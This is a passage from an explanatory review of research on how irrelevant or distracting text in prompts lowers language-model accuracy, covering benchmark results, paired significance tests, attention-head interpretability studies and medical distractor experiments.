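| One detail left for the model to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Similar distractors did harm when they contained a competing way to solve the problem. In arithmetic, a question about Julia's scones might come with a distractor about Julia's cookies that involves different operations. In the chains, the names in the question identify the right chain, and similar distractors helped slightly.

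The analogy results are harder to interpret because the items may have become ambiguous. The similar distractors there use the same kind of pair, such as a state and a city, but a different rule. The instruction in the published prompt is to use "the SAME transformation", but nothing marks which examples go with the new pair. When only one of five sets of examples follows the right rule, even a careful reader may be unable to tell which one. The score of 21.0% is about what a model would get by picking one of the five sets at random. The 8.1-point drop in arithmetic is therefore better evidence that a competing operation misleads models.

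Shuffling the statements across problems lowered arithmetic scores by 34.4 points, while adding 49 irrelevant problems lowered them by only 14.0. The shuffled prompt contains the same statements as the ordered one and is no longer. Each line also keeps a label, such as [2.3] for the third line of the second problem, so the model could in principle restore the order. But shuffling across problems also moves the needed statements apart and puts irrelevant ones between them. Shuffling within each problem, which mostly avoids this, lowered scores by 13.2 points. Disorder can evidently lower scores about as much as distraction, and the two together lower them much more. GSM-DC, the graph-based arithmetic test, also shuffles its sentences, so its problems with distractors may be hard partly because the needed facts are scattered.

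Chroma found that all 18 models it tested did better when the sentences of the haystack were in random order. It had expected the opposite and has no explanation for the improvement. The finding is compatible with that of Gupta and colleagues, because they scrambled the steps of the problem itself, whereas Chroma scrambled text that the model didn't need.

The averages in CogLoadBench hide odd results for single models. Having to remember three words seemed to have no effect on average, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic score from 58.5% to 73.0% and lowered the other four models' scores by 1.0 to 6.0 points. As with the random passages that seemed to help Llama 3 8B, the first thing to check would be the answers to the clean version.

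Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models on real documents. Going from 1 contract extract to 50 lowered their average F1 by 26.9 points, and going from 1 research paper to 7 lowered it by 22.0. The study didn't include prompts of the same length padded with neutral filler, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from the content of the extra documents.

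### Whether the drop could be chance

Suppose a tester runs 200 problems in both versions, and the model solves 190 clean and 170 with the distractor. Because the problems are the same, the tester can compare them one by one:

| | Right with the distractor | Wrong with the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 166 | 24 |
| Wrong without it | 4 | 6 |

The model lost $b = 24$ problems and gained $c = 4$. With $n = 200$ problems, the drop and its standard error are

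$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{20}{200} = 0.10, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{26}}{200} \approx 0.025.$$

The drop is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 15. Treating the two versions as tests of unrelated problems would have raised the standard error from 2.5 points to about 3.0. Pairing reduces the error because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems.

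McNemar's test asks whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance. It uses only the 28 problems whose result changed. If the distractor made no overall difference, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so a split of 24 to 4 would be like getting 24 heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{400}{28} \approx 14.3,$$

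well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With so few changed problems, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 5,600 tries.

The result shows that the distracted version is harder, but not whether the distractor's content makes it harder. To find out, the tester should run the same test on the distracted version and the version with neutral filler. If the model solves 184 problems with the filler, then 3 points of the drop come from adding any text and 7 from the distractor's content.

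Reporting only the losses can be misleading. On 2,067 picture questions in *MoGround*, the caption made LLaVA-1.5-7B lose 128 correct answers and gain 107, while InternVL3-8B lost 61 and gained 37. Overall accuracy fell by almost the same amount, 1.0 points for LLaVA and 1.2 for InternVL3, and the drop is significant only for InternVL3 (McNemar's statistic is 5.9, against 1.9 for LLaVA). Judged by losses alone, LLaVA would look four times as distractible, because it lost 13.6% of the answers it got right without the caption and InternVL3 lost 3.4%. LLaVA's answers are less stable, and the caption changed them in both directions.

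### Repeated runs and related problems

Chance alone can change many answers between two runs of the clean version. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would, on average, lose 18 of 200 problems on the second run and gain another 18. A tester who saw only the 18 losses might attribute them to distraction. To be evidence of distraction, the run with irrelevant information should show clearly more losses than a second clean run, or fewer gains.

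Running each version of each problem several times gives a more precise result. The tester then calculates the share of correct runs for each version of a problem, takes the difference, and averages the differences over all problems. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of problems. Rodionov and colleagues ran each of 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times with and without Shakespeare. This measures the effect on those 30 problems very well, but it is less informative about olympiad problems in general because repeated runs don't add new problems.

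Problems made from the same template count as partly the same problem. Suppose the 200 problems came from 10 templates with 20 problems each. The variance then grows by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of problems per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between the effects of the distractor on two problems from the same template. With $m = 20$ and a modest correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 5.6 points, and a drop of 10 points is no longer clearly different from zero. A simple remedy is to calculate one drop per template and treat the ten drops as the data.

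CogLoadBench shows how much supposedly equivalent sets of problems can differ. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.5%, 92.0%, 97.0% and 100% on the ordinary ten-chain prompts, depending on which factor's set of 200 problems was used. The standard errors are at most 2.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that range. A tester who took the clean score from one set and the distracted score from another could find a 10-point drop that distraction didn't cause, or miss a real one.

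### Easy problems, hard problems and relative drops

The same drop in points can mean different things at different levels of accuracy. If one model falls from 95% to 85% and another from 50% to 40%, both lose 10 points. The first loses 10.5% of its clean score and the second loses 20%, so the second looks more distractible. But the first model's errors triple, from 5% to 15%, while the second's grow by a fifth. None of these measures is always the right one, so a report should give the scores with and without the distraction so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Averaging over several tasks can distort the comparison further, as the harmonic mean in NoisyBench did.

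A test can miss distraction if the clean problems are too easy. In the main part of *MoGround*, some questions have their answer in the caption, and the picture is the distractor. The models answered at least 99% of these correctly from the caption alone, and adding the picture changed at most 0.5% of the correct answers to wrong ones. When the researchers switched to reading-comprehension questions from exams, which the models answered correctly 66% to 96% of the time, the picture changed between 0.7% and 8.8% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

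Rodionov and colleagues saw the same pattern within one set of problems. Adding Shakespeare barely lowered accuracy on the olympiad problems that the models usually solved, and most of the loss came from problems of medium or high difficulty. A tester should therefore include problems that the model solves only some of the time, and report the drop separately for easy and hard problems. As with the problems selected for GSM-IC, the clean score should come from a fresh run, not from the runs used to sort the problems.

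## Looking inside the model for the cause

Controls can show that a distractor's content lowered a score, but not how it did so. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine and change its internal calculations. Most of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another.

### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. At the last position, where the model predicts the next token, head $h$ adds

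$$o_h = \sum_p \alpha_p v_p, \qquad \sum_p \alpha_p = 1,$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the attention weight on position $p$ and $v_p$ is the head's transformed copy of the vector there. The model calculates its logits from the final vector at the last position, so each head's output makes some tokens more likely and others less.

Suppose the prompt is "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is", and a head puts a weight of 0.6 on "Computers" and 0.1 on "Germany". If $v_p$ for "Computers" has no effect on the logit of "Berlin" and $v_p$ for "Germany" would raise it by 5, the head adds 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to that logit, all of it from "Germany", the position with the smaller weight.

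There are also other reasons why a high attention weight on a distractor is weak evidence that it affected the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and some can cancel what others add. After the first layer, the vector at "Germany" may also contain information about "Computers", so the weight on that position doesn't necessarily measure attention to the word "Germany" alone.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

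*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights give different predictions. Both should hold if attention weights explain a prediction.

Neither held consistently. On movie reviews, the weights' rank correlation with the effect of deleting each word was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, the model put most weight on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

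Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but not the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found those weights separately for each text, by shuffling the originals or by an automated search, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

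Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter held all the weights equal, F1 on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there proves little. They also trained models to produce alternative weights across a whole dataset and gave those weights to a simpler model that reads each word separately. On movie reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights were clearly better on three of four datasets and no better on the fourth. A follow-up, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), reports that attempts to train such alternatives for question answering and inference tasks failed.

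The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention weights can carry useful information about which words tend to matter without proving that a particular word caused a particular answer. The experiments mostly used small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so their numerical results don't carry over to transformers. The objection that attention doesn't prove causation still applies, including to the finding by Lee and colleagues that models put more attention on the distractor when they answer incorrectly. That correlation suggests where to look for a cause, but confirming the cause requires an intervention.

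| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a head | Sets its output to zero | The model uses something the head writes, which may include useful information |
| Masking | Stops the head from drawing on certain positions | The head's access to those positions matters, although its weights on other positions also rise |
| Patching | Replaces an internal vector with the one from another run, such as the clean version | The difference between the two vectors matters |

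Each intervention needs a control, such as the same change to randomly chosen heads, because almost any large enough change will affect the output.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models for contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour any token seen in the prompt. One question was what colour mangoes are on the inside. The researchers put a sentence about the inside of a banana, an unrelated fact, or a single random word such as "Promotion" before it. In each case, the key word from the added text became a more likely answer. Its probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, but it usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the word typically remained an unlikely answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

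To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each head in Llama 3.1 8B an on-off switch. They then trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right token and the distracting one, with a penalty for switching off many heads. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. These are the averages on test questions that they had not used to choose the heads:

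| | Heads on, no added text | Heads on, distracting text | Heads off, no added text | Heads off, distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right token | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Turning the heads off returned the distracting token to roughly its level without the added text, while the correct token kept the small boost from having another sentence about capitals in the prompt. But the correct token ranked first in all four conditions, so the distracting text would not have changed the final answers.

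Switching off these heads reduced accuracy on arithmetic, spelling and translation by at most about 3 points. The evidence that the model still recalls other facts is less clear, because the published table probably contains an error. For each of the 15 kinds of fact, it lists the same accuracy for the altered model whether the right answer must be among the top 3 tokens or the top 10.

The number of attention heads ranged from 30 to 110 depending on the kind of fact, and the sets only partly overlapped. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that 2% to 4% of all heads mattered for at least half of 16 kinds of fact. They also measured the probability of whole sentences in 26 models. The models tended to favour a sentence from the prompt even when it was false, but the effect was weaker in larger models.

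Larger models seem to be less affected by false statements but more affected by meaningless text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised the logit of its wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. These results are compatible with Liu and Chu's, because Liu and Chu used only meaningful sentences. However, the Cerebras-GPT models are old and small, and a larger logit for a random word doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers.

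### Tracing the loss of support for "Berlin"

Entrainment explains why "Computers" becomes more likely after "Computers are useful", but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls. *The Intrusion Pathway*, by Kukreja and colleagues, looks for the cause in five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL. All are base models, which have not been further trained to act as chatbots.

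They first examined three places where the irrelevant sentence might do its damage.

1. The model could lose its information about Germany. It did not: the facts they could detect at the subject's position were effectively unchanged.
2. Heads could copy "Computers" to the last position, where it might interfere. Some heads do copy such words. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the word's vector but kept the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the new word. But stopping eight of these heads from reading the irrelevant sentence changed the right answer's logit by only about 0.1 at most.
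3. Heads that normally find the answer in helpful text could read the wrong sentence instead. They mostly ignored it, giving unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a sentence that stated the answer.

They then scored every head on a set of questions, with and without irrelevant text:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \max\left(0,\; d_i^{\text{clean}} - d_i^{\text{distracted}}\right).$$

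Here $a_i$ is the head's total attention to the irrelevant text in prompt $i$, and $d_i$ is its direct contribution to the right answer's logit. If a head gives the irrelevant sentence 0.4 of its attention and its direct contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that prompt adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the head's score. Kukreja and colleagues call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads.

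This score selects heads whose support for the right answer falls, so finding that fall in the selected heads is expected. Kukreja and colleagues got better evidence by patching the heads on new questions. Replacing the output of the top twenty heads with their output from the clean prompt recovered between 18% and 93% of the lost logit in four of the five models, while patching random heads recovered 2% to 5%. In the fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, there was no loss to recover, because short irrelevant sentences raised the right answer's logit on average.

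### Why copying is not the whole explanation

Copying "Computers" raises that word's logit. This can make "Berlin" less probable, because probabilities sum to one, but it doesn't change the logit of "Berlin". To explain why that logit also fell, Kukreja and colleagues split each intrusion head's output into the part from the irrelevant sentence and the part from everywhere else.

The irrelevant sentence supplied much of the added support for its own words but took away almost none of the support for the right answer. That support fell almost entirely because the rest of the prompt contributed less than before. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' total support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of that drop came from the irrelevant sentence.

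Attention weights sum to one, so attention to "Computers" must be taken from other parts of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost all of the attention that moved to the irrelevant sentence came from the marker at the start of the text, not from the question. Reduced attention to the question therefore can't be the full explanation, and what the heads draw from the question must also have changed.

### Two ways to recover the lost accuracy

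Kukreja and colleagues then tried to repair four models on four tasks: GSM-DC, GSM-IC, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with research abstracts. These are the shares of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered:

| Intervention | GSM-DC | GSM-IC | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean state swapped in | 96.7% | 108.8% | 85.5% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| About ten heads masked | 57.3% | 58.5% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 56.9% |
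| Twenty heads masked | 28.8% | 27.8% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% |

The first intervention also runs the clean prompt and, each time the model writes a token, copies the clean run's vector at the last position into the distracted run. The 97.6% recovery is little evidence of where the damage began. In Llama 3.1 8B, the swap happens at layer 30 of 32, when the clean run has nearly finished working out its next token, so the copied vector nearly gives the model the clean answer. The intervention is also no use as a remedy, because anyone who has the clean prompt can use that instead.

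Masking is more practical. At the last position, it stops about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the model's attention heads, from reading the added text. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, and left out heads that help the model use relevant text. The set of twenty includes some of these helpful heads, which may be why masking more heads recovered less.

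The mask's benefit varied widely. Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs to HotpotQA questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four irrelevant paragraphs, the model scored 44% whether or not the mask was used.

The average of 57% is also somewhat uncertain. For PubMedQA, an appendix that compares all the interventions under the same conditions gives 45.3% instead of 63.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. The masked runs may also have used different questions from the other runs, in which case part of the recovery could be due to a difference in difficulty. On HotpotQA and PubMedQA, every published accuracy for the clean, distracted and swapped runs is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 questions, but many of those for the masked runs are odd.

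A more basic puzzle is that masking the ten heads barely reverses the loss that motivated it. On the factual questions, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit in Llama 3.1 8B by 1.45 on average, and the mask raised it by only 0.009. The mask may therefore help on the longer tasks for a different reason from the one the "Berlin" example suggests.

Someone also has to specify which text to mask. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and one with the answer, blocking twenty intrusion heads from attending to either sentence made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. A search system that could tell the two sentences apart could leave out the irrelevant one, so the mask would be unnecessary.

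Intrusion heads appear to be different from entrainment heads. None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 8B is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This is weak evidence on its own, since two random sets of those sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. Their locations differ more clearly, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

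The main models have about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-2 XL is smaller. Kukreja and colleagues also tried the swap on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they didn't try the mask on those larger models. Even the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B shares only about six of the ten masked heads with the base version, so anyone using the mask on another model would need to find that model's heads first.

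### Whether synthetic text uses the same heads as real text

Many distractor tests use artificial text, which may not engage the same parts of a model as real documents. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, studied this question for training data. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, using real or synthetic examples of three tasks: answering a question from one paragraph, answering three-hop *MuSiQue* questions, and citing the documents that support a statement. The synthetic examples ranged from paragraphs written by a language model to lookups in lists of meaningless symbols.

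They then looked for retrieval heads, which find a needed token in the text as the model writes it. For an answer $y$, a head's score is

$$S_h = \frac{|G_h \cap y|}{|y|},$$

where $G_h$ is the set of tokens that the model wrote while the head put its highest weight on the same token in the answer's original location. If a head does this for two tokens of a four-token answer, it scores 0.5.

After training on real *MuSiQue* examples, Llama had 129 heads with a retrieval score above zero and reached an F1 of 0.45 on the real task. After training on realistic synthetic examples, it had 112 such heads and an F1 of 0.41, and after training on symbolic ones, 74 heads and an F1 of about 0.33. About four fifths of the heads found after synthetic training also appeared after real training. Across the datasets, models whose retrieval scores were closer to those from real training generally did better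 on the real task, but models with equally close scores could still perform very differently.

To test whether the shared heads mattered, Zhao and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from a model trained on real data into one trained on synthetic data. On the one-paragraph questions, this raised the F1 of the model trained on symbols from 0.48 to 0.73, while patching random heads raised it only to 0.50. The synthetic training had apparently involved useful heads without teaching the model to use them well on real text. On *MuSiQue*, however, the same procedure lowered one model's score from 0.37 to 0.29.

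More realistic training text did not always lead to higher scores. On the one-paragraph questions, Llama scored 0.45 with no extra training and 0.31 after training on the most realistic synthetic data. It scored 0.48 after training on symbols and 0.83 after training on real data.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that using the right heads is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. The evidence that it is not sufficient is stronger, because the patching shows directly that the same heads can work better or worse. Someone designing a distractor test could compare the retrieval heads a model uses on the test with those it uses on real documents. Low overlap would be a reason to doubt the test, although high overlap would not be enough to validate it.

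### The Extraneous Load Score

Gupta and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to detect hard-to-read prompts before the model answers, whereas the methods described so far look for the parts of a model that cause an error. They trained their Extraneous Load Score on pairs of prompts from CogLoadBench that present the same problem in an easier and a harder way. For each prompt, they calculated 30 measures of the model's activity, such as how large its internal vectors are, how much they change between layers and how closely those for the context match those for the question. They then trained a separate small neural network for each model to tell the harder version from the easier one using these measures.

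They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harder version gets a higher score than a randomly chosen easier one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for five models on problems left out of the training:

| Change to the prompt | Prompt length alone | Simple classifier on the model's internal vectors | Extraneous Load Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
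| More similar distractors | 0.488 | 0.777 | 0.924 |
| A second task | 0.787 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Shuffled statements | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| A detail left to infer | 0.487 | 0.641 | 0.705 |

Some of these perfect scores are easy to get, because a prompt with more problems is longer and a prompt with a second task contains an extra instruction. A high AUC therefore shows that the model's internal state differs between the two kinds of prompt, not that the model is having difficulty with the task. The score for similar distractors is more impressive, since neither prompt length nor the simple classifier distinguishes those prompts as well.

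When Gupta and colleagues made the arithmetic problems and analogies themselves harder, accuracy fell by 16.9 and 56.6 points respectively. But the score changed by only about 6% of the usual gap between easier and harder presentations, rising for arithmetic and falling for analogies. The score is therefore not just a measure of difficulty, and a low score doesn't mean that the model will answer correctly.

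The score also doesn't generalize well to kinds of change that were absent from its training data. With one kind left out of training, the average AUC was 0.650, and it was close to chance for similar distractors, second tasks and details left to infer. Adding four pairs of the missing kind raised the average to 0.850. A tester could therefore adapt the score to a new kind of distractor with little data, but can't rely on it to discover one.

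Finally, they steered two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a version of the score refitted to predict lost accuracy. They found the direction in each model's internal vectors along which the predicted loss grows, and reduced the vectors' component in that direction while the model read contracts or research papers. Across 12 combinations of model, document type and kind of distraction, this raised F1 by an average of 0.42 points, while steering along a random direction lowered it by 0.03. The changes ranged from −0.24 to +1.76, and only the largest gain was more than twice its standard error. Steering therefore recovered very little of the loss from adding irrelevant documents, which had averaged 22 to 27 points on the same kinds of question.

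## Whether distractor scores predict failures in real use

A hospital that reads that a model loses 10 points to irrelevant sentences in exam questions will want to know what this means for its own records. A distractor score could help predict three outcomes:

- Ranking: models that do better on the distractor test also do better on realistic tasks, such as summarizing legal documents.
- Errors from surplus text: models with larger drops make more mistakes in use because of irrelevant text in the prompt.
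- Misgeneralization: models with larger drops more often behave competently but follow the wrong cue or goal when conditions differ from training.

Researchers have studied the first of these quite well and the second a little. They seem not to have tested the third at all.

### Ranking models on realistic tasks

The largest comparison is Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, a benchmark with seven categories of long-context task. One category consists of synthetic retrieval tests. The others are closer to real applications, such as summarizing, putting search results in order of relevance and answering questions with citations. For 35 models, they compared the rankings on synthetic and realistic tasks at 128,000 tokens, using Spearman's rank correlation:

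$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tasks. Identical rankings give $\rho$ = 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a needle test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on summarization. The squared differences sum to 4, so $\rho$ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

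The plain needle test had a correlation of 0.8 or less with every category of realistic task, and the correlations for RULER's average score were all below 0.85. Tests with more distracting text correlated more strongly with the realistic tasks, especially RULER's tests with competing needles and HotpotQA questions surrounded by wrong passages from a search engine. One reason is that most models found the plain needle either nearly always or almost never, so the test barely separated the models within each group.

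These are some of the scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Plain needle | Harder retrieval tests | Questions with retrieved passages | Ordering search results | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 99.9 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 91.0 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 90.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

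Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the four at ordering search results, but someone choosing a model by the plain needle test would have rejected it. It scored 91.0 on the harder retrieval tests, so it could evidently find facts in long text. Refusals or badly formatted answers may have lowered its needle score.

HELMET dates from 2024 and tested models that are now old. A newer study, *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), found much higher correlations. It hid short questions in long documents, each next to a label such as "anchor4", and asked models to answer the question next to a given label. A second version added very similar labels, or repeated the same label with conflicting content. Across 11 open-weight models, scores on the first version had a correlation of 0.95 with the average score on three realistic benchmarks, and scores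 on the second had a correlation of 0.94. Another synthetic test, OOlong-synth, had a correlation of only 0.17.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because this needle test was far from saturated. The best model scored 74%, which left plenty of room for models to differ. The sample was also small. With 11 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.78 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.94, and roughly −0.5 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.17. The real uncertainty is greater, because several of the models are closely related.

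The versions with and without distractors ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of about 0.94, based on the published scores), and Xiao and colleagues didn't control for general capability. Both versions may simply measure how good a model is, so we can't conclude that resistance to distraction itself predicts good results.

The correlations in both studies also use accuracy with distractors present, not the drop in accuracy that distractors cause. Subtracting one of Xiao and colleagues' scores from the other roughly estimates the drop, although the two versions use different items. The difference was 40 points for a version of Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest entries, and 3 points for the weakest model, whose score could fall by at most 5. Since the stronger models also did better on the realistic benchmarks, a larger drop in points went with better performance. The correlations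 can therefore support a distractor test only if it ranks models by their scores with distractors present.

A way to take general capability out of the comparison is to test several versions of one model. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, extended Llama 3 8B to 64,000 tokens using three methods of representing the order of tokens: the standard one (RoPE), one that removes some of its components abruptly, and one that fades them out (CoPE). The three versions scored within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These are their scores at 64,000 tokens:

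| Version | Plain needle | Rival needles | Summarization | Questions about long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.7 | 96.0 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Abrupt removal | 99.3 | 89.3 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| CoPE | 99.7 | 99.7 | 30.9 | 15.1 |

The plain needle test did not reveal a nearly threefold difference in summarization among the three versions. The test with rival needles separated them somewhat, but at 32,000 tokens all three scored at least 98% on it, while CoPE was already far ahead on summarization (32.8, against 21.8 and 18.6). A comparison of three versions can't establish a correlation, but it does show that models with equal needle scores can differ greatly on realistic tasks, even when their general knowledge is the same.

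Realistic tasks also remain difficult for models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can combine information from long, fragmented medical records for insurance and healthcare reviews. An answer passes if it is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. In late 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a pass rate of 43.9%. The records contain a lot of irrelevant text, but the benchmark has no version without it, so the results don't show whether distraction caused the failures.

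### Errors from surplus text in medicine

Medicine has the most evidence on errors caused by surplus text, though most of it still comes from exam questions or short invented cases.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one sentence to each question in a set from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, using a medical term from a wrong answer. Some sentences use the term as a joke or metaphor, and others apply it to someone other than the patient. In one question, a man has slurred speech and smells of alcohol. In the added sentence, his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms and cited the candy as support.

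Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. Proprietary models lost about 4% on average, and general open-weight models about 11%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. GPT-4o described one of the jokes as a hint, as an exam candidate might reasonably read an odd detail. A model might treat the same remark differently in a doctor's notes, although software that drafts notes from recorded conversations could well include such remarks.

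The same study contains the most direct test of prediction. Vishwanath and colleagues also gave the models passages retrieved from a medical textbook, as a real system might to improve its answers. Accuracy changed by between −10.3% and +1.9%. Models that lost more accuracy to the jokes and bystanders also tended to lose more to the textbook passages, but with an $r^2$ of 0.17 for the jokes and 0.18 for the bystanders, each distractor score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between models in how the passages affected accuracy.

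The correlation between the two losses may overstate how well one predicts the other. Both are calculated from the same clean score, so a model that was lucky on the clean questions appears to lose more in both comparisons, and this alone creates a correlation. A separate clean run for each comparison would remove this problem. More capable models also lost less to the added sentences, and general capability could explain much of the remaining correlation.

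A distractor score may predict which models are more distractible better than it predicts how many errors they will make. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made a harder set of sentences for the same exam questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote eight candidates for each wrong answer, and they kept the one that pushed it most strongly towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students at a medical school checked 100 of the resulting questions, and neither found one in which the sentence changed the correct answer. These are the average results for five of the nine models:

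| Model | Clean | With Vishwanath and colleagues' sentences | With the harder sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Phi-4 | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |

The two sets of drops rank the nine models similarly, with a correlation of about 0.75, although both are again calculated from the same clean score. The harder sentences typically lower scores by two to three times as many points. Neither set of drops estimates how often a model would go wrong on real notes, because nobody selected the text of real notes to mislead it.

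In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) used inputs closer to a real patient record. They asked models whether a chest X-ray was normal, then added up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain scan. With five reports, the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open-weight model, fell from 79% to 66%. MedGemma 1.5, which Google adapted for medicine, fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. The added reports were synthetic, and the study had no comparison with neutral filler of the same length, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the reports' content rather than their length.

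Restrepo and colleagues got a more dramatic result in the same study when they replaced the patient's text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 18%. The text was evidence about the diagnosis, and GPT-5 scored 83% from the original text alone, without the X-ray. The experiment shows that the models relied on the text more than the image. It should not count as evidence that they can't ignore irrelevant text, such as a report about a knee.

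### Changes in how patients write

Patients also differ in how they write, and a model shouldn't recommend different care because a message contains a typing error. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered messages from cancer patients and from people asking for medical advice on Reddit. The changes included extra spaces, typing errors, hesitant wording, colourful language and a different gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and a medical model, answered each message, and the researchers recorded whether the answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or get a test or other resource.

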